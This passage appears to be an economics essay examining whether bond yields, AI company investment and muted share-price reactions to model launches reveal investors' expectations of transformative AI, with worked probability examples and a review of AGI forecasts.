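| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

It hardly matters in the model whether AI turns out well. If transformative AI were certain to be safe, the 45% forecast would imply a rate of 5.8%; if it were certain to kill everyone, 6.3%. Either way, a bond's later payments become nearly worthless to its owner, which gives a useful shortcut:

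rise in the real rate ≈ yearly probability of transformative AI

A 50% chance within five years, for example, is about 14% a year, close to the 13 points in the table.

The 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors put very low odds on transformative AI within ten years. The evidence about longer horizons was weaker. Even if transformative AI is impossible, their model predicts a rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate. That error is as large as the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

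In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the rate had reached 2.75% by 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considered this within the historical range and far below the rate people in San Francisco should expect if they are right about AI.

A yield of 2.75% is consistent with some belief in transformative AI. If the rate would be 2% without AI, the remaining 0.75 points correspond to a chance of about 7% within ten years and 20% within thirty. If it would be 1%, the chances are 16% and 41%. Nobody can observe the rate without AI, so bond yields can't show which estimate is closer. But a 50% chance within five years would require a real yield of roughly 15%, too far above 2.75% for any plausible estimate of the rate without AI to explain the gap.

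### Why real rates have risen

In September 2026 Halperin told Roytburg that, as a rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real interest rates. If investors believed the AI executives who talk of growth of 5%, 10% or more, real rates would be near 10%, enough to "swamp everything else".

Roytburg put the rise in real rates since 2021 at three to four points. Halperin's rule, applied mechanically, would imply an equal amount of extra growth. But real rates were unusually low during the pandemic, and in March Halperin had said that monetary policy probably explained the rise since then. He also thought that companies borrowing to build data centres were probably pushing rates up already. He said that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. They do rule out growth of 10% or 30% within a few years.

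Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cast some doubt on Halperin's explanation. They estimate that news about monetary policy explains the recent rise in the long-run real rate no better than news about AI or government budgets does. However, their study looks at particular dates, so it would miss a gradual change in investors' views.

Real rates kept rising during 2026. In July, 许 (2026) reported in *AI交易和高利率，下半年必须有一个先死？* that the US ten-year real yield had risen 33 basis points since January. The strategist David Woo attributed this to unexpectedly strong economic data from April on. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, as AI companies and governments sold more bonds.

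Professional investors and commentators draw opposite conclusions from these yields. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* treats high long-term yields as a sign that investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, though the asset manager is unsure that it will. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, thinks real rates are too low for a lasting productivity boom. He uses the boom that began in the mid-1990s as his comparison, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7%. Both are discussing growth a point or two above normal, far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI.

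### Objections to reading beliefs from bonds

The argument depends on the link between growth and interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) found this link using inflation-protected bonds from four countries and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. But real rates in the essay's data never exceeded 5%, so nobody has seen how they respond to the prospect of 30% growth.

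Evidence about how people would respond to a risk of extinction is more indirect. The essay cites a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but they can't show whether bond traders think this way about AI.

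The theory also has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth only meant more of the same goods, a rich person would soon have little use for another dollar. But if it also brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, money could stay valuable and people would still want to save. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper acknowledges such models, along with models in which consumers are short-sighted and others in which people judge their standard of living against everyone else's. In all of these models, investors could expect faster growth without real yields rising.

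Unequal gains are another possible exception. Chow and colleagues replied in 2023 that rich investors have more influence on asset prices, so the reluctance of AI's winners to save should have the larger effect on rates. They added that growth of 30% could hardly happen without benefiting most people. Using a later model, Maresca reached the opposite conclusion about rates and, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution, advised caution in using bond yields to judge what investors expect. The interest-rate argument is therefore strong against near-certainty of an imminent explosion, but much weaker against a moderate probability of transformative AI.

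Even a correct reading of bond yields wouldn't show why investors give transformative AI little weight. An investor who has studied the subject and one who has never heard of it would both accept a real yield of 2.75%.

### What AI companies' spending implies

The companies building data centres seem to expect far more from AI than bond yields imply. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 add up to about $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) worked out what a profit-maximising company would have to believe to spend this much.

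In the model, a company adds capital until the last dollar invested just breaks even, so the most profitable amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. The investment projected up to 2027 is justified only if productivity in the AI sector jumps to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

The model allows for further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in each of two years before 2030. For later years they use share prices to estimate a chance of about 4% a year. Depending on how many jumps occur, AI adds between 5% and 58% to US GDP by 2030. Expected long-run growth is

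4% × (2.7 − 1) ≈ 7% a year

once AI makes up nearly the whole economy.

By Halperin's rule, that should add several percentage points to real interest rates. Wachter and Wachter calculate a rise of only about half a point for investors with fairly ordinary risk aversion. Their figure is lower because further jumps are uncertain, and about 44% of their simulated twenty-year paths contain none after 2030. Safe bonds are most valuable in those disappointing futures, so investors who fear such an outcome buy them, which keeps yields low. Shares pay most when everyone is already rich, so investors demand about three points of extra yearly return to hold them.

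The half-point estimate comes from a simplified calculation in which AI adds about 3.7 points to average consumption growth, not the full 7. Wachter and Wachter say this calculation understates the effect. With much lower risk aversion, the estimated rise is nearly two points. They also estimate that healthier government finances could offset 20 to 40 basis points of any rise in observed yields. Still, the model shows that investors could take very fast growth seriously while real yields barely changed.

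But capital spending reflects what technology managers believe, and bond buyers may disagree with them. Managers may be wrong. Telecommunications companies' investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, and several of the biggest spenders later went bankrupt. Managers may also be spending because they fear falling behind a competitor, and in the model that spending would count as a forecast of higher productivity. The 2027 figure is also Wachter and Wachter's estimate, since none of the five companies had given formal guidance for that year.

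### News that investors overlook

Information can be public for some time before investors work out what it means. Lopez-Lira and Tang, in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), had language models judge whether news headlines were good or bad for the companies they named. These judgments helped predict the next day's share returns, so prices had not fully reflected the headlines at first. The delay was greatest for small companies and bad news.

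These were delays of a day or so in reacting to news about particular companies. News of a new AI model may take longer to interpret, because an investor has to work out what a puzzle score implies for the automation of jobs, and then what that automation implies for growth, profits and interest rates. A technology analyst may understand the score but have no reason to forecast GDP, and the bond traders who do make such forecasts may never look at AI test scores.

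Early 2020 is the best recent example of investors being slow to price a large change in the economy. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 still closed at a record high on 19 February, then fell 34% in less than five weeks. Some of the fall was due to new information, including the outbreak in Italy and the lockdowns that followed. But the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan was public knowledge while share prices were still rising.

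Investors who overlooked the pandemic realized their mistake within weeks, because infections soon appeared where they lived. AI could remain easy to overlook for longer, because a model can become much better at mathematics without visibly changing national economic statistics. An investor who ignores such progress may therefore lose nothing for years.

A more direct case is a February 2026 essay by the research firm Citrini, written as a memo from June 2028 describing how AI had replaced office workers, cut their spending and caused a slump. In the Mercatus Center interview, the host, David Beckworth, said that share prices had reportedly fallen in response. Halperin saw this as a sign of how far ahead investors look. It could equally suggest that many of them had not thought the matter through, because an imagined future is not new evidence about what AI can do. The delayed fall after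 DeepSeek R1 could suggest the same. Neither case is conclusive, since other news may have moved prices on those days.

Investors sometimes notice obscure things. Chow and colleagues mention the economist Armen Alchian, who found that lithium producers' share prices had soared around the American hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium. After the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible supplier before any official finding. In both cases, a trader who guessed correctly knew which shares to buy or sell, but the choice is less obvious for someone who concludes that o3 brings AGI closer.

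Government bond yields fell around the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, which suggests that some bond investors had not overlooked AI and connected it with the wider economy. Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic change in the volume of Treasury trading around releases. That finding doesn't show how many investors were paying attention, because prices can move without extra trading if buyers and sellers change their minds together.

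### How a correct believer can lose money

Suppose a fund manager is convinced that transformative AI is coming and that real interest rates will rise. The natural trade is to short long-term government bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them, and hoping to buy them back at a lower price.

The potential gains from betting on higher interest rates are large. Chow and colleagues considered a fund of inflation-protected bonds whose price falls by about 20% for each one-point rise in rates. On their rough estimate, a three-point rise would lower the price by 60%, or by about 45% after allowing for the smaller effect of each further rise. They estimated that investors could make $1 trillion or more from such a rise in the US government bond market alone.

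The manager also has to keep the fund's clients until rates rise. Suppose the fund has $100 million of client money and shorts $200 million of these bonds. If rates first fall by one point, the bonds gain about 20% and the fund loses $40 million. The clients, having lost 40% of their money, withdraw the rest, and the manager has to buy the bonds back at the higher price. If rates then climb by four points, the manager was right about AI, but the fund no longer has a short position with which to recover the $40 million.

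*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why professional traders can fail to correct a price they know is wrong. They mostly invest other people's money, and clients judge them by recent results. If the mispricing grows, traders betting against it lose money, and their clients may withdraw funds just as the trade becomes more attractive. This risk increases the longer a price can stay wrong, and a bet on transformative AI could take a decade to pay off.

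Long-term yields fell by about ten basis points around an average AI release, so the manager's $200 million short position would have lost about 2%, or $4 million, each time. The manager would have lost more around the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward, even though those releases strengthened the evidence for the manager's belief.

The trade made money over the whole period. The 30-year real rate rose by 1.15 percentage points between the end of 2022 and March 2026, which would have lowered the price of such bonds by a little over 20%. But the S&P 500 gained more than that in 2023 alone, about 24%. If Halperin is right that monetary policy caused most of the rise in rates, the manager profited without being right about AI.

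Limited capital was probably a better explanation in 2022 than it is now. When Chow and colleagues wrote, investors other than the government held about $17 trillion of Treasury bonds, far too much for a few believers to move prices. Since then, AI companies have begun to make much the same bet as someone shorting those bonds, and on a huge scale. A company that sells long-term bonds to pay for data centres promises fixed payments in return for cash today, as a short seller does, so it gains if rates later rise. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. These companies can move interest rates, and their borrowing may partly explain the rise in real yields during 2026.

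### Profits that come too late to matter

A trader who correctly bets on an AI catastrophe gains nothing if it kills them before they can spend the winnings. Chow and colleagues acknowledged that bond prices might therefore never correct if a hostile AI took over suddenly. But they thought that expecting this outcome required assuming a very abrupt takeover and being very sceptical about how well markets work. If the danger increased gradually, interest rates should rise while traders were still alive to benefit.

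A good outcome can make the trade nearly as pointless. Suppose an investor gives a 40% chance to a world of plenty in which everyone is 20 times richer, a 10% chance to extinction, and a 50% chance to life going on as usual. A trade would earn her $100,000 in the world of plenty and cost her $10,000 if nothing changes. Its expected profit looks excellent:

0.4 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $35,000

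But if being 20 times richer makes each extra dollar worth a twentieth as much to her, the $100,000 feels like $5,000 does today. The calculation becomes

0.4 × $5,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$3,000

The investor is right to refuse the trade, even though she gives transformative AI a 50% chance and would make money on average. Prices then don't reflect her belief, and no amount of extra capital would change that.

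Someone who expects money to lose its value should borrow and spend now, and doesn't need to wait for any bet to pay off. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and otherwise expects the same income as today. At an interest rate of zero, borrowing $10 costs this person only $5 on average, and the loan stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%. If enough people thought like this, their borrowing would raise rates immediately.

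Most people can't borrow much against an income they may never earn, because lenders want collateral. They can save less, but someone who is only 20% sure of transformative AI still needs a pension in case it doesn't arrive. The prospect of worthless payoffs explains why few believers bet on AI for profit, but it explains less well why wealthy believers, who could easily spend more, would leave interest rates unchanged.

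Money might also become more valuable. In Maresca's (2025) model, AI takes over human work, and each household's share of the resulting income depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%. Actual rates are far lower, so investors either don't expect transformative AI soon or don't expect it to reward wealth in this way.

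### AI shares as insurance

People who fear that AI will take their jobs have a different reason to buy shares in the companies that would profit, since gains on the shares would help offset their lost wages. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), by the economist Andrew Chen, is based on this idea. Investors may pay a high price for AI shares because the shares should do well when their owners most need money.

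As an invented example, a worker sees a 5% chance that AI will halve her income. An AI share will be worth $300 if that happens and $90 if it doesn't, or $100.50 on average. Assume that a dollar is worth four times as much to her once her income has halved. She then values the share at

0.05 × $300 × 4 + 0.95 × $90 = $145.50

By the same reasoning, a safe payment of $100 is worth $115 to her. If a new model leads her to put the risk at 10%, the share becomes worth $201 to her and the safe payment $130. News that AI is a greater threat to her livelihood therefore makes her want more AI shares and more bonds.

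If investors buy AI shares as insurance against AI, that would fit the fall in bond yields around releases, and the gains of companies with high exposure to AI. It doesn't explain why Nvidia's shares hardly moved, because demand for insurance should have raised their price. It also makes the level of AI share prices harder to interpret, because a high price may reflect fear of AI as well as confidence in its profits.

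Wachter and Wachter's model predicts the opposite. In the model, an AI boom makes the average investor richer, so AI shares pay most when extra money matters least, and investors want a higher return for owning them. The two predictions differ over who gains from the boom. AI shares add to the risk of an investor who already owns a large part of the AI industry, but reduce it for someone who lives on a salary from work that AI could replace. Those workers could not buy shares in either leading lab on a stock exchange, though, while both labs were private.

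### Telling doubt, oversight and inability apart

All three explanations predict quiet share prices at a launch, but they differ in other ways.

| | Survey answers | Trades | What would move prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | A low probability, with reasons | None based on transformative AI | Better evidence of AI's economic effects |
| Oversight | No considered answer | None based on transformative AI | A vivid account of facts already public |
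| Inability | A high probability | Small or none | More capital or better ways to bet |

A useful survey would ask professional investors how likely they think transformative AI is by certain dates, how it would affect profits and interest rates, and whether they have traded on those views. The surveys that Chow and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper questioned other groups. In one, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, and the median economist expected it after 2070. If investors get their views from economists, doubt is a natural explanation for prices in 2023, but forecasts made before GPT-4 are weak evidence of opinion in 2026.

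Analysts' long-run growth forecasts can help because, unlike share prices, they don't combine profits with discount rates. AllianceBernstein reports that AI spending has already raised expectations of long-term US growth, which counts against the idea that everyone has overlooked AI's effect on the economy. But forecasts of slightly faster growth are compatible with doubt that AI will be transformative. Asking forecasters for the probability of growth above 10% would be more informative, since an average can hide a small chance of an enormous change.

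Option prices could show whether investors are betting on such extreme outcomes. A five-year call option with a strike price of twice the current index level pays out only if the index more than doubles. If the index has a yearly volatility of 16%, interest rates are 4% and dividends are 1.3%, the standard pricing model puts the chance of a payout at about 4%. Option prices much higher than the model implies would suggest that some investors are betting on a boom, although they wouldn't show that AI was the reason.

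Low option prices would be harder to interpret, because an option that pays out in a world of plenty is worth little to someone who will be rich anyway, and no option pays anyone after extinction. Surveys avoid this problem because people can give a probability even for outcomes in which they would have no use for the money.

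## Whether muted reactions are evidence against short AGI timelines

The argument from small share price moves to long AGI timelines has two steps. First, share prices barely moved when OpenAI announced o3, so investors did not come to think that AGI was much closer. Second, investors are usually right about such things, so AGI probably isn't close.

An invented example shows how the two steps combine. Suppose that if AGI really is close, a launch like o3's has a 50% chance of making investors raise their estimate of AGI's probability, and that if AGI isn't close, the chance is 30%. Suppose also that share prices surge 40% of the time when investors raise their estimate, and 10% of the time when they don't, because of other news. The chance of a surge is then

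AGI close: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

AGI not close: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

A muted reaction therefore has a 75% chance if AGI is close and an 81% chance if it isn't. That gap of six points is the product of two differences:

(50% − 30%) × (40% − 10%) = 6%

The first bracket measures how well investors' beliefs follow the truth, and the second measures how well prices follow those beliefs. If either is zero, a muted reaction is no evidence about AGI timelines. For example, if private companies were going to collect all the profits, the index would stay flat even if investors had perfect foresight. And if investors were only guessing, prices would not be informative about timelines even if they revealed investors' beliefs exactly.

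### A change in belief and its level

The main problem with inferring investors' beliefs from a price reaction is that the reaction measures how much they changed their minds, not what they believed to begin with. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that AGI within a few years would make listed companies worth 50% more. Investors then see a launch that is twice as likely if AGI is close as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 2). The table shows how much share prices should rise, depending on how likely investors already thought near-term AGI was.

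| Probability before | Probability after | Rise in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 33% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 67% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 89% | 3.2% |
| 95% | 97% | 0.8% |

Investors who had dismissed AGI and investors who were nearly certain of it would both hardly react, but the same news would move prices by more than 6% if investors were undecided. A muted reaction is therefore evidence against one combination, in which investors were unsure about AGI, saw the launch as strong evidence for it and expected listed companies to gain a lot. If investors who put the probability of AGI at 20% saw the launch as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, their estimate would rise to just under 22%, and share prices would rise by only 0.7%.

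Nvidia's shares fell after Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Roytburg concluded that investors either didn't believe him or had already priced AGI in. The fall is compatible with both of these opposite beliefs.

The level of share prices could show whether investors already expect AGI, if anyone knew what shares would cost without it. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's 2023 essay on interest rates, pointed out that nobody does. Nvidia was then worth $400 billion, and the commenter couldn't tell how much of that came from hopes of an AI boom. Nvidia's value has since passed $5 trillion, but its chip sales have also grown enormously, so the problem remains. The commenter suggested comparing AI companies with other companies. That would help reveal hopes of a boom in the AI industry, but it would miss any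 gain that investors expected AGI to bring to all companies equally.

Real interest rates would be higher if investors were nearly certain of explosive growth soon, but current rates are consistent with investors expecting an AGI that changes the economy slowly.

### Three answers in probabilities

Suppose someone gives short timelines a probability of 30% before looking at share prices. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, AGI arrives within a few years in 300 and later or never in 700. If a muted reaction has probability 0.6 under short timelines and 0.8 otherwise, it occurs in 180 of the 300 worlds and 560 of the 700. Having seen a muted reaction, this person should now believe in short timelines with a probability of

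180/(180 + 560) = 24%

The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The next table repeats the calculation for two other pairs of probabilities. Its last column shows what the same person should have concluded if share prices had surged instead.

| Muted if timelines are short | Muted otherwise | Short timelines after a muted reaction | Short timelines after a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 29% | 36% |
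| 0.6 | 0.8 | 24% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 9% | 77% |

The pair 0.8 and 0.85 suits someone who thinks share prices would probably have barely moved whether or not AGI is near. Investors may have expected the launch, the profits may go to private labs and customers, and daily noise can hide a gain of a percent or so. These explanations are about as plausible if AGI is near as if it isn't, so they barely change the estimate.

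The figures of 0.6 and 0.8 are justified only if investors know something about AGI and listed companies would get a fair part of the gains. If so, the reaction was muted partly because investors considered the evidence and doubted that AGI was close. Their doubt deserves some weight, though they could be wrong and prices are a noisy measure of what they think.

The pair 0.2 and 0.9 requires much more. Investors would have to recognise a step towards AGI within days and be surprised by it, listed companies would have to collect much of the profit, and the gain would have to outweigh the effect of higher discount rates. GPT-4's launch fails the surprise condition because people had already been using the model in Bing for weeks. The two leading labs were private at the time of all three launches that people usually cite, so it is doubtful that listed companies would have collected much of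 the profit.

The last column is a useful check on the choice of numbers. The numbers that cut the probability from 30% to 9% after a muted reaction also raise it to 77% after a surge, because the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each reaction is, has to equal the 30% estimated before the launch. A person who would have dismissed a surge as hype therefore can't also claim that a muted reaction cuts the probability to 9%.

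The same rule means that if a surge would have been evidence for short timelines, a muted reaction is at least slight evidence against them. The less likely the surge was, the weaker that evidence is. Suppose a surge would have raised the probability of short timelines from 30% to 45%. If the chance of a surge was 25%, a muted reaction lowers the probability to 25%. If the chance was only 5%, it lowers it to 29%.

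However, a surge would not necessarily have been evidence for short timelines. A muted reaction could even be evidence for them, though few people would argue that it is. If AGI were close, share prices might react less than they otherwise would, because investors had already priced it in or feared that it would be dangerous. If the probability of a muted reaction were 0.9 under short timelines and 0.85 otherwise, observing one would raise the estimated probability of short timelines from 30% to 31%.

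### Why thirty quiet launches count for little more than one

Applying the likelihood ratio again for every quiet launch is a mistake, since anyone who did so would become almost certain that AGI was far off just because the labs released a lot of models. At 0.75 per launch, three launches would lower the probability from 30% to 15%, and thirty would lower it to less than 0.01%. Even the mild pair of 0.8 and 0.85 would lower it to 6% or 7% after thirty launches.

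The launches are not independent tests, because whatever kept share prices from moving much at one was probably still there at the next. OpenAI, for example, was private in March 2023 and still private in December 2024. Investors who ignored benchmark scores one year probably ignored them the next.

Suppose there may be a lasting reason for quiet prices, in which case every launch is muted. If there isn't one, each launch has a 20% chance of being muted. Suppose the lasting reason exists in half of the worlds with short timelines and in three-quarters of the others, where it includes well-founded doubt about AGI. A single launch is then muted with probability 0.6 under short timelines and 0.8 otherwise, exactly as before. But the result of repeating it is very different:

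| Muted launches in a row | If independent | With a possible lasting reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 15% | 22% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | 22% |

If share prices barely move after two or three launches, there is almost certainly a lasting reason. Further muted reactions only confirm that a reason exists, without helping to identify it. A launch after an important change, such as Anthropic's stock-market listing, is more informative.

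### The case for deferring to investors

In their 2023 essay on interest rates, Chow and colleagues ask whether people should change their timelines because markets don't expect AGI very soon, and answer "Probably!"

They write that the current price of a security is "almost certainly wrong", but that it is the best available guess because nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low. They also doubt that clever traders would pass up the large profits from correcting a serious mistake in interest rates.

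This argument doesn't require most investors to understand AI. A few well-informed traders with enough money can move a price, since they have the most to gain from trading on what they know. For example, lithium producers' shares rose by 461% around the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, while shares in producers of other metals that might have been used in the bomb stayed flat. Chow and colleagues contrast markets with forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where nobody gets rich by correcting a mistaken forecast.

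In the lithium case, though, some people already knew the answer, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Inferring timelines from market beliefs requires markets to forecast important outcomes well over long periods, and the essay lists testing this ability as future research. The essay also describes its argument as only one of several models that people should use in thinking about timelines.

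They don't extend the argument to share prices. In the appendix they call it "simply futile" to extract AI timelines from them. They argue that high share prices could only reflect AI that leaves shareholders alive and still owning their property, so the prices contain no information about the risk of a catastrophe, and that even good AI could lower share prices by raising discount rates. Halperin still held this view in September 2026, when he told Roytburg that stocks are "a giant pain in the butt because they reflect many different things". So the most prominent defenders of deferring to markets reject the kind of evidence a muted launch provides.

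A sceptic in the forum discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* makes a stronger claim. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI.) Comparing investment in AI with chess, the sceptic argues that if computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but Deep Blue's chess in 1996 was not strong evidence for it. The sceptic also writes that "The market isn't pricing in AGI", citing a search through analysts' reports.

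A muted reaction can be stronger evidence against short timelines than a surge would be for them. Suppose the probability that share prices would surge is 95% if AGI is close and 60% if it isn't, since investors often get carried away. A surge would then raise the probability of short timelines only from 30% to 40%, while a muted reaction would lower it to 5%. The chess comparison works because a system with general intelligence could almost certainly learn chess. Investors are much less certain to bid up listed companies if AGI is near, and someone who thinks AI shares are in a bubble has a particular reason to doubt investors' judgement.

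### Replies from people who expect AGI sooner

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues, argues that well-informed investors can't profit from transformative AI, so prices never reflect what they know. (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis.) In its example, a machine pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then everyone is either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters, so on the last day the machine is worth nothing to its owner. Anyone who buys it earlier has to hope to sell it to somebody who doesn't understand this. A well-informed investor therefore won't pay for it at any point, however certain the payout is.

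A bet on higher interest rates has the same weakness, according to the reply. Rates would rise before transformative AI only if something like tens of millions of ordinary savers noticed it coming and saved less. An investor who bets on higher rates is therefore betting on when the public will notice. The reply concludes that interest rates tell us less about what experts foresee than about what fairly well-off American and European households believe.

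Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, disagreed in the comments, writing that people who foresaw AI's growth "have already made a lot of money investing in Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI". They didn't have to wait for AGI to profit, because each advance raised expectations of future sales, and they could sell their shares while money still mattered. He knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it through AI shares. But he wrote that they had too little capital to set the prices of whole industries, and that other investors "largely don't have short AI timelines".

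The reply's author agreed with all of this. The machine example used Chow and colleagues' definition of transformative AI for the sake of argument, and was "not an attempt at describing reality as accurately as possible". In a more realistic world, where savings keep some value after AGI, people can bet on it.

On Shulman's account, prices are low because most investors don't expect AGI soon. We can therefore still mostly infer investors' beliefs from prices, but those beliefs are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Somebody who already knew that most investors doubted short timelines learns nothing more from a flat index, and still has to judge whether those investors have better reasons for their doubt than other people have for expecting AGI soon.

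Another commenter, writing on the appendix about share prices, gave a reason to think that the market as a whole may not reflect the chance of the world ending. Fund managers earn money by working out which shares will do better than others, so the prices of different companies should be fairly accurate relative to each other. But the commenter wrote that "no quant will be paid to try to find out" whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, since the useful advice to a client would be to spend the money instead of investing it. The commenter admitted to stating this more strongly than they believed it. The argument does fit the evidence from model releases, around which the relative prices of companies moved more than the market as a whole.

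Investors could not have relied on AI researchers to correct them either. In December 2024, the month o3 was announced, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations that describe fluid flow. Investors who followed the best available expert advice in 2024 would have had little reason to buy shares because of o3.

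### What happened after o3

AI models kept improving in the two years after December 2024. ARC Prize introduced two harder successors to the puzzles that o3 had done so well on, and models soon mastered those too. So investors correctly foreseeing a stall can't be why share prices barely moved that month.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
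| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath | 40% (end of 2025) | 94% (September 2026) |

The ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize, and the FrontierMath scores from Todd. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the first version of Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that kept the model's earlier reasoning available between steps. The size of that difference suggests that the test partly measures how well the surrounding software suits the model.

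FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the experts and professional forecasters on the same panel. AI passed 32% within months and nearly reached 97% more than three years early. By October 2026 it had also solved hundreds of important open problems.

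Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. What they promised within 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the errors he found are large, and several of the forecasts were his own. In one, he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

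So the muted reaction to o3 was not followed by a stall, but investors weren't necessarily wrong. Some may have expected rapid progress all along, so o3 gave them no reason to buy. Others may have had no view about mathematics benchmarks and considered only whether AI would soon transform profits and growth. They have not yet been proved wrong about that. Todd, like most of the forecasters, had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

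Revenue grew faster than expected. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would be $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it reached a yearly rate of $100 billion in July. That is a lot for two companies, but only about 0.3% of US GDP.

The progress itself is better evidence about timelines than the share prices were. Suppose the advances of 2025 and 2026 were twice as probable under short timelines as otherwise. Someone whose estimate had fallen from 30% to 24% because of muted reactions should then raise it to 39%. An estimate that had fallen only to 29% should rise to 45%, and one that had fallen to 9% should rise to 16%. The factor of two is invented, and people who expected fast progress without AGI would choose a lower one. But if a muted reaction had a probability of 0.6 under short timelines and 0.8 otherwise, any factor above 1.33 would more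 than offset it.

Investors can also affect timelines, which makes it harder to treat share prices as a forecast. *How likely is financial market skepticism to substantially delay ASI?* (Pretentious Penguin, 2026) appeared on 21 November 2026, after share prices had fallen on the same day as news of major AI results in mathematics. It raised the possibility that superintelligence could be one to five years away if investment continued, but that investors might not be willing to pay for the computing it needs. If so, doubt about AGI could help to delay it. A long fall in AI shares might have that effect, but a muted reaction to a launch wouldn't, because it leaves the labs' access to money about where it was.

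### When AGI is now expected

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years (2028 or 2029). Earlier that year he had said three to five years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

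*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several AGI predictions and the definitions behind them. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so Lee doubts that anyone will be able to say whether the prediction came true. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, uses a demanding definition, and its median forecast is 2050.

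| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 (65% chance) |
| Metaculus | A "weakly general" AI | September 2027 (median) |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | A general AI, including robotic abilities | November 2030 (median) |
| LEAP | Better than top experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times a person's cost | 2050 (median) |

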